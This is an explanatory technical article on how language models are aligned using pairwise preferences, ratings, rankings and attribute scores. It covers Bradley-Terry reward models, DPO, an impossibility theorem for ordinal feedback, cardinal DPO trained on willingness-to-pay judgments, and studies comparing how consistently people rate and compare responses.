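# Learning from ratings, rankings and several attributes instead of pairwise preferences

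## How models learn from comparisons, and what other feedback can be collected

A large language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it further so that its responses suit the people who use it. Most of the feedback for this further training comes as pairwise preferences, in which an annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators can also say how much better one response is, call the two equal, score each response on its own, put several in order, mark a response as simply good or bad, or score its correctness and its length separately. Each form of feedback needs its own statistical model and its own training loss, the number that training reduces. Each also requires an assumption about how clearly good responses differ from bad ones, and the difference is often unclear. *HelpSteer2-Preference*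 (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people compare each pair of responses, and for 22% of the pairs their average judgment, after rounding, was no preference.

### From choices to a reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The standard way to improve a policy with preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a model that can follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for the quality of the response. Third, they generate responses with the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy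 towards higher scores.

A choice between two responses contains no number, so the second step needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

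Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.31 at a difference of 1 and 0.05 at a difference of 3. It keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches zero, so a single recorded choice always pushes the two rewards further apart, whether the annotator saw a large difference or almost none. The formula predicts an even split for responses of equal quality, but an even split can show up in the data only through conflicting choices, on the same pair or on similar ones. A dataset that merges its annotators' votes into one label per pair discards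 their disagreement.

Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the result. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that Bradley-Terry rewards are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. These rewards also have no zero point that marks an acceptable response. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen response in the data need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

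### From RLHF to direct preference optimization

A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy that maximizes its scores without limit can drift away from them. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

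The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which leaves less room to increase reward.

This procedure involves several models at once and constant sampling from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. Collecting terms turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

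$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only for identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

$Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward removes the difficulty. Let $\rho^*(y)$ stand for $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of $y$. Then

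$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so the term cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and its ratio $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\rho^*$, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

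The quantity $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO can therefore represent any reward that Bradley-Terry could recover, but it also omits whatever Bradley-Terry omits.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on a weight, which is the logistic function of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether the two responses are nearly equal in quality or one is correct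 and the other is nonsense.

The DPO loss also constrains only the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the log ratios differ by $\log 4$. The difference and the loss are the same if the preferred response falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. Lambert describes both probabilities falling in this way. The fall in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement.

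Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, in a November 2026 edition, writes that DPO is far simpler to run but that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out".

### One judgment in seven forms

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and why. A model gives three responses:

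- A: About 70 °C. Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure, and on the summit the air pressure is about a third of its value at sea level.
- B: About 70 °C, because the air pressure is lower.
- C: 100 °C. Water boils at 100 °C everywhere, because the boiling point is a fixed property of water, and altitude changes only how long the pan takes to heat.

Suppose an annotator finds A slightly better than B, considers both good, and sees that C is wrong. Here is that judgment in each form of feedback. Attribute scores run from 0 to 4.

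| Form | What the annotator enters | What the record keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A over B; A over C | The order of two responses | The size of the difference; whether either is acceptable |
| Graded comparison | A slightly better than B; A much better than C | The order and a rough size of the difference | Whether either is acceptable; how much "slightly" amounts to |
| Tie | A and B equal | The absence of a clear difference | Small differences; whether both are good or both bad |
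| Rating, 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 1 | A level for each response | Differences smaller than one step |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C | The order of all three | The distances: A to B looks like B to C |
| Good/bad label | A good, B good, C bad | Which responses are acceptable | The order of A and B |
| Attribute scores: correctness, completeness, brevity | A 4, 4, 3; B 4, 3, 4; C 0, 1, 2 | Where each response is strong or weak | The overall verdict, until someone weighs the attributes |

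The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) divides feedback into ordinal feedback, such as choices and rankings, which gives an order but no distances, and cardinal feedback, such as ratings and attribute scores, in which the size of a difference has meaning. But ratings may not be cardinal, because the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues call their 0-to-4 scores ordinal, yet they train a reward model to predict them with a squared-error loss, which treats the steps between scores as equal.

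Ratings lose small differences between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators both rated and compared responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Rankings keep these differences, and one ranking of $m$ responses yields $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, but ranking becomes more tiring as $m$ rises.

A tie can mean several things. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes a graded comparison as a whole number from $-K$ to $K$, whose sign gives the better response and whose size gives the strength of the preference. Level 0 covers both an annotator who finds the responses about equal and one who is unsure. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the form offered no tie, to discourage noncommittal answers. Zeros arose only when annotators disagreed and their votes, such as $-1$, $-1$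 and $1$, were averaged and rounded.

Developers can always reduce a more detailed record to a less detailed one, and they often do. Lambert describes a common method of making preference pairs from ratings, which matches the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. In the Everest example, this yields either A over B or A over C. The rating gap (the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's) is 1 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The DPO loss does not include this gap, so it does not distinguish a close pair (one with a small gap) from a pair with a large gap.

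### Three meanings of "separable"

Outputs are separable if an annotator can sort them into good and bad with little doubt. For a pair of responses this can mean three different things:

- Separable by distance: the two responses are far apart in quality.
- Separable by a standard: one response lies above the lowest acceptable quality and the other below it.
- Separable on every attribute: one response is better in each aspect that anyone scores.

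In the Everest example B and C are separable in all of these senses, and A and B in none. Other pairs are mixed. Score depth and brevity from 0 to 10, take the plain average as overall quality, and set the standard at 5:

| Preferred (depth, brevity) | Rejected (depth, brevity) | Overall quality | By distance | By a standard | On every attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 3, 8 | 8.5 against 5.5 | yes | no | no |
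| 7, 4 | 4, 5 | 5.5 against 4.5 | no | yes | no |

Both lines show trade-off pairs, in which each response beats the other on some attribute. One response can also beat the other on every attribute even when the two are close and both are well above the standard, as when one scores 9 and 9 and the other scores 8 and 8.

Whether the order of two responses is enough, or their quality also matters, depends on how training uses the pair. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that raising one response and lowering the other makes sense only if one is good and the other poor. If both are good, the policy should imitate both, and if both are poor, it should unlearn both. Lambert, by contrast, holds that models can still learn from a well-labeled pair in which both responses are correct or both are wrong. These positions conflict less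 than they seem to, because a reward model needs only the order, which a pair of good responses can supply. DPO, however, acts on the probabilities of the responses themselves, so with the same pair it pushes a good response down relative to the other.

### Datasets and tests

Most of the experiments on richer feedback draw on a few public datasets:

- UltraFeedback: Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4 score four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
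- HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA: people scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* adds graded comparisons for this dataset.
- HelpSteer3: Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 graded comparisons from more than 6,400 people, among them specialists in science, programming and thirteen languages other than English.

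Two tests measure the finished policy, and in both a language model acts as the judge:

- AlpacaEval: the judge compares the policy's responses with those of a baseline model, and the score is the share of wins. Longer responses used to win too easily, so a later version, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes, estimates the effect of length with a logistic regression and corrects for it.
- Arena-Hard: the judge writes a detailed comparison of two responses before it names the better one, and the result is again a win rate.

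Other tests measure the reward model:

- RewardBench: each item in *RewardBench* (2024) is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and the score is the share of items in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. By May 2025 the best models exceeded 95%.
- RM-Bench: *RM-Bench* (2024) tests subtle differences in content under misleading style. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, each prompt has three chosen and three rejected responses, in a concise, a detailed and a heavily formatted style, and the hardest comparisons set a plain correct response against a more elaborate wrong one.
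- RewardBench 2: Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ask the reward model to find one correct response among four, and scores fall about 20 points below those on the original.

Measuring how often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one only makes sense if one response is better, and it gives no credit for scoring equally good responses similarly. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does give credit for this. Its questions have many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers.

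## What a choice between two responses does not reveal

Training changes a policy's responses to thousands of prompts at once, and a change that improves some responses can make others worse. To judge whether the change is worthwhile, a developer needs to know how much each gain and loss matters, but a pairwise choice records only which response is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that no training method can recover this missing information from choices alone.

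### The impossibility theorem

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer wants the best model overall, so the ranking that finally matters is a ranking of whole models, each of which responds to every prompt.
2. No feasible model is best on every prompt. Training keeps the policy near the reference model, and its weights can represent only some policies. Choosing a model therefore means trading gains on one prompt against losses on another.
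3. Annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time and record only their order.
4. The order within each prompt does not settle how to trade one prompt against another. No algorithm that receives only such comparisons can therefore always pick the feasible model that the developer prefers.

Their example compares two models on three prompts. On a medical prompt, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100. On each of the other two prompts, B is better in spelling or style, an improvement worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall, by 100 to 0.4. The recorded choices show only which model won each comparison, so they don't show that A's win was critical.

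Two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose models 1 and 2 are the only feasible ones, and they differ only on prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, with model 1 better on $x_1$ and model 2 better on $x_2$. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt. The first values the gain on $x_1$ at 3 and the gain on $x_2$ at 1, and so prefers model 1. The second reverses these values and prefers model 2. Both developers would produce the same dataset of choices, however large. An algorithm given that data and the two models therefore returns the same answer for both developers, which is wrong for one of them.

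The theorem rules out a method that always succeeds, but it does not imply that methods based on choices usually fail. If some feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses would be enough to find it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the DPO loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is limited evidence of trade-offs, because noise or poor generalization can also raise the loss on some examples, even when improving the others did not require it.

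Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a reward model is for finding good responses, so it only has to put responses in the right order, and any transformation of the true reward that preserves order will do. This is correct when a developer samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, but not when there are trade-offs between prompts. In the medical example, if the better responses to the three prompts have rewards of 100, 0.2 and 0.2, and the worse ones have a reward of 0, A's total is 100 and B's is 0.4. Changing 100 to 1 and 0.2 to 0.9 keeps all the responses in the same order, even across prompts, but A's total becomes 1 and B's becomes 1.8.

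### Whether the frequency of a choice measures its strength

The proof assumes that annotators are perfectly consistent. Real annotators are not, and a defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that their inconsistency reveals how strongly they prefer one response to another. The more often people choose one response over another, the larger the reward difference that the model infers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) confirm in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this would work in the ideal case where one person follows the Bradley-Terry model and judges the same pairs many times. The choices would then reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant.

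Whitfill and Slocum raise two objections. The first is that how often annotators prefer a response does not measure how much better it is. For example, two responses might be identical except for an obvious spelling error, while in another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry would assign both improvements the same reward difference, even though accurate health information matters far more than correct spelling.

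The disagreement depends on an assumption about noise. In Sun and colleagues' account, an annotator judges each response by its true utility plus a personal bias, and the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. If so, a 95% majority always represents the same difference in utility. The spelling error breaks this assumption because annotators judge an obvious flaw with little noise, whether or not it is important. In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap in utility makes a preference more reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but a preference can also be reliable when the gap is small.

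Choice frequencies are also nearly the same for large and very large differences in reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on fitting rewards to human choices, adjusted the formula because people make mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference. If an annotator answers at random 2% of the time, they choose the better response 99% of the time whether the rewards differ by 10 or by 100.

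The second objection is that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so there is no frequency to observe. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people judge the answers of anonymous models. The Arena data they describe cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model appearing in over 26,000 on average. A preference dataset with $N$ responses usually has $N/2$ comparisons, one for each pair.

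A reward model can partly make up for this, because it assigns similar rewards to similar responses, so choices on similar pairs work like repeated judgments of one pair. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated reward differences approach the true ones, given enough comparisons, a smooth true reward and the right noise. The guarantee weakens as the probability of a choice nears 0 or 1, so they conclude that the compared responses should be relatively close in reward. Bradley-Terry can therefore measure the distance between two responses only where annotators sometimes disagree. If everyone picks the same response, the choices reveal little more than the order.

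*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the frequency of a choice reveals about the strength of the preference. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and also marked their preference as slight or clear. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model scored 52.6% on RewardBench 2. Training the model to give larger reward differences to pairs on which the annotators agreed more raised the score by 3.0 points. Using the slight and clear marks in the same way added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement, which is a frequency of choice, was therefore more useful in this test than stated strength, though annotators had only two levels for stating it.

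When the team instead used agreement as the probability of the choice in the Bradley-Terry loss, the gain was 0.5 points and again not significant. In this dataset, the order of the frequencies helped, but converting them into distances did not. Since RewardBench 2 is about correctness, a better score on it does not show that agreement measures how much an improvement matters.

### When users differ

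Whitfill and Slocum consider a single preference, the developer's, across many prompts, while Gölz and colleagues consider many users and a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues also assume that the policy can be adjusted freely at each prompt. This assumption removes the trade-offs of the impossibility theorem, but a choice between two responses still does not reveal how strongly a user prefers one to the other.

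In this model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$, where $\kappa$ sets how reliably the choice follows the utilities. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to the average utility of the policy that a method produces. A distortion of 1 means that the method's policy always achieves the best possible average utility.

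For a numerical example of their key construction, let $\kappa$ be 5. One user in five values response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority picks $a$ over another response 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so together they pick it in almost exactly half of the comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. The data therefore don't distinguish $a$ from the other responses, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other response is 0.08.

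If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This bound is about 1.1 when $\kappa$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5 when it is 10. Information is lost because the logistic curve flattens, so when a user cares ten times as much about the difference between two responses, their choice probability is not ten times as far from one half. If the probability rose linearly with the difference in utility, average win rates would reveal average utilities. The bound also rises with $\kappa$, so more information about the strength of preferences is lost when each user can tell the responses apart more reliably.

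RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do not achieve the bound. Their distortion is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, and it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$ when the policy has to stay near the reference model. A single reward function cannot match all the win rates of a mixed population, so it fits the frequently compared pairs best. If the policy has to choose between two responses that users rarely compared, the fitted rewards may put them in the wrong order. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted policy, achieves the bound exactly.

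### Comparisons across prompts, and lotteries

Premise 3 of the theorem says that annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so one option is to have them compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend this for another reason. Under their assumptions, the rewards of two responses differ by more on average when the prompts differ, so annotators label a larger share of the pairs correctly.

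Simply asking which response is better does not reveal the right trade-off, however. Whitfill and Slocum show that, under standard axioms, a developer's ranking of models follows from a sum of expected rewards over all prompts:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Like Bradley-Terry, this sum does not determine a zero point for each prompt's rewards. Adding 1,000 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the ranking of models, but it can reverse comparisons between those responses and responses to other prompts. Asking annotators whether a poem is better than a bug fix therefore gives no information about trade-offs unless they measure both from a common zero.

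Comparing improvements is more useful. An annotator could say whether replacing $y_1$ with $y_1'$ on one prompt matters more than replacing $y_2$ with $y_2'$ on another. One such answer settles the two-prompt case in the proof, but even a full ranking of improvements does not settle every case. Improvements worth 100, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same order as improvements worth 3, 2 and 2, yet the largest outweighs the other two combined only in the first set. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet showing that if the set of items is rich enough, the order of the differences in utility between them determines all utilities up to a unit and an added constant. Roughly, there have to be enough intermediate items to measure a large difference by adding up small ones.

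Choices between lotteries can show how prompts are weighed against each other only if the lotteries involve more than one prompt. In the Everest example, suppose an annotator prefers receiving B for certain to an even chance of A or C. B's utility then lies above the midpoint between the utilities of A and C, which no ordinary choice could show. The proof still holds with such lotteries, because they leave the prompt's overall scale open. The two developers can agree about every lottery over responses to a single prompt and still weigh the prompts differently. A choice between a small chance of fixing the medical error and the certainty of a better style on another prompt would fix that scale. With the values in the medical example, the two options are equally attractive when the chance is 0.2%.

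### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum took a more direct approach, which economists use to value goods without a market price. They asked annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five annotators gave over 25,000 such judgments on response pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dialogue dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The annotators estimated that each judgment took 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice.

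In one judgment with a high value, 6.34, the question is about common data structures. One response lists and explains them, and the other is a spreadsheet error message. In a judgment with a low value, 0.13, both responses explain the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one is more formal and informative.

Let $w$ be the stated value of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$. The reward model minimizes a squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss:

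$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

With the implicit reward in place of $r$, this becomes a variant of DPO that they call cardinal DPO, or CDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y') - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y) - w\big)^2$$

Unlike the DPO loss, the CDPO loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards differ by $w$, and rises if they differ by more. For the "nuclear family" pair, training aims at a difference of only 0.13. At the start of training, the data-structures pair affects the policy about 49 times as strongly as the "nuclear family" pair, whereas DPO gives both the same weight. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, if the judgments cover every prompt and every pair of responses, a policy that maximizes the average of rewards fitted this way is always the one the developer prefers.

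That guarantee depends on several assumptions about money and scale:

- An extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much the person has already spent. Only then is a $5 improvement worth five times as much as a $1 improvement.
- Stated amounts match what people would really pay. Nobody paid anything here, though the authors cite a meta-analysis of earlier studies in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly.
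- Annotators' scales are comparable once each person's values have been divided by their standard deviation. For a single person this division is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change which model is best. Across people it erases real differences: someone who finds most improvements trivial ends up with the same spread as someone who finds most of them important.
- The annotators' values can stand in for those of the developer, whose preference the theorem is about.

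To check the data, Whitfill and Slocum trained one policy with CDPO and one with DPO, then compared each policy's differences in implicit reward with the stated values on held-out pairs. The squared error was 55.92% lower for CDPO. The stated values therefore contain learnable information that order alone does not provide. But CDPO was trained to minimize this error, so part of the reduction may come from getting the typical size of the differences right rather than from distinguishing important pairs from trivial ones.

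They also argue against Bradley-Terry because the stated values do not follow a logistic distribution. This is a weak argument, since the model assumes logistic noise in judgments of the same pair and makes no assumption about how true differences vary across pairs.

Three experiments tested whether the extra information leads to better models. The first is the closest to the theorem. Two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall, and training only had to decide how to mix the two. Over 401 trials, CDPO put more weight on the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a tie between the models counted as correct for both. Knowing which response annotators preferred was thus enough in most trials, and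 when it wasn't, knowing how strongly they said they preferred it usually gave the right answer.

In the second experiment, a reward model acted as the annotator. DPO used only the sign of each reward difference, while CDPO used the difference itself. The CDPO policy reached a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. This is a best case, because the labels contained no human noise and came from the same reward model that scored the results.

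The third experiment used the human judgments to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as a language model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
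| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some where the stakes were higher. But both policies ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance, and the 55% increase in wins on Arena-Hard is only about two percentage points. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly.

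### How much the plain choice already contains

An analysis of the HelpSteer3 dataset in the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, however, seems to suggest that a choice leaves out little about what the majority prefers. Several annotators judged each pair of responses, and each gave a choice, a strength of preference and a written explanation. The survey measured how much each of these reveals about the majority's preference, using mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It estimated this by training a simple classifier to predict the majority's choice, first from one annotator's choice alone, then with the strength added, then with the explanation as well. The choice supplied most of the information, and strength and explanation added only a little.

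The target in this analysis, however, is only which of two responses most people prefer. Once a classifier knows which response an annotator chose, the strength of that preference can help only by indicating how likely the annotator is to be in the majority. The analysis shows that plain choices are an efficient way to learn the majority preference. But a choice does not reveal whether the preference is worth 100 or 0.2, which is the information missing in the impossibility theorem.

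The result changed when the target was the strength of the preference. The written explanations supplied 0.89 bits about how strongly the annotator preferred the response, beyond what the choice revealed, and explanations shuffled among annotators supplied none. Some of this may repeat the annotators' strength ratings, since a person who marks a response as slightly better may well write that it is slightly better, but those ratings still recorded information that the choices did not contain.

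## Whether people rate as consistently as they compare

Ratings could show how much better one response is than another, which a choice between the two doesn't show. Two ratings also imply a choice, but collecting ratings instead of comparisons loses nothing only if that implied choice is as accurate as a direct one. The usual argument for comparisons is that people compare faster than they rate, and that they put two items in the right order more often when they choose between them directly.

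### Seven tasks, rated or compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. For each of seven tasks they assigned 100 workers at random to one of two versions. Some workers entered a number for every item, and the others picked the item with the higher number from each pair. The team then converted the numbers into choices, counting a tie as half an error. These are the figures from a later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015):

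| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
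| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no true answer, so an error in these two tasks means that workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was more accurate in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes, which people can judge directly by eye or ear. For taglines, the task closest to judging a model's responses, rating did slightly better. The advantage was larger in the 2014 version, which gave an error of 46% for rated distances.

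These times are for a whole task. Workers who compared gave one answer per pair, so part of the saving may come from answering fewer questions. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) timed single judgments in a study of 360 people. Rating one summary of a news article took about as long as choosing between two, but rating one color-adjusted photograph took longer than choosing between two.

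### Where the error in a rating comes from

A simple model separates the sources of error. Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of a response. Annotator $p$, working at time $t$, forms the score

$$s = a_p + b_p\, q(y) + d_{p,t} + \varepsilon$$

and then rounds it to the nearest level on the scale. Here $a_p$ is the annotator's general leniency, $b_p$ is how widely they spread their scores, $d_{p,t}$ is their drift over time, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. If one person rates both responses in a single sitting, leniency and drift cancel out of the rating gap, and $b_p$ affects only its size. If different people rate them, the order itself can come out wrong, as when a strict annotator gives the better response a 3 and a lenient one gives the worse response a 4.

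*Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (Yasuda and Toda, 2024) lists the habits that distort ratings of synthetic speech. Listeners may use only a narrow part of the scale, shift all their scores up or down, or spread their scores over the whole scale regardless of how much the quality varies. Spreading matters most when the outputs are similar in quality. If every response is good, an annotator with this habit will still give some of them low ratings.

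A common correction is to subtract each annotator's mean rating and divide by that annotator's standard deviation. This works if everyone rated a similar mix of responses. Otherwise, an annotator who received better responses looks lenient, and the correction erases a real difference in quality. Having all annotators rate a few of the same responses helps show whether high ratings come from leniency or from better responses.

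Drift in an annotator's own ratings seems to be a smaller problem than disagreement between annotators, at least over short periods. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5 and later repeated 24 of these judgments. They gave the same score in 16 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the other scores all changed by one point. Two different annotators differed by at least two points in 16 to 22% of cases. The sample is small, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

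Rounding is a separate source of error because it hides small differences, such as those that annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* noticed when they compared responses with equal scores. Correcting for an annotator's mean and spread does not recover these differences. A scale with more levels can, but only if annotators can tell the levels apart.

### Rating and comparing the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of feedback on the same material. Alpaca-7B, a small model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo rated responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of the ratings, compared pairs of them, with "equal" as an allowed answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo saw each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as equal. The researchers then converted the ratings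 into choices and checked them against the direct comparisons:

| Ratings and comparisons give | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one and a choice in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite choices | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one method gives a tie and the other a choice, partly because the two methods differ in how finely they divide quality. People's ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs and their comparisons on 30.9%. Still, agreement of roughly 40% is weak, since two unrelated sets of judgments with the same shares of ties and choices would match on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

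The difference in protocol may not explain why ratings and comparisons disagree, because people also disagreed with each other when they all made comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Switching from comparisons to ratings therefore changed the result about as much as switching annotators did.

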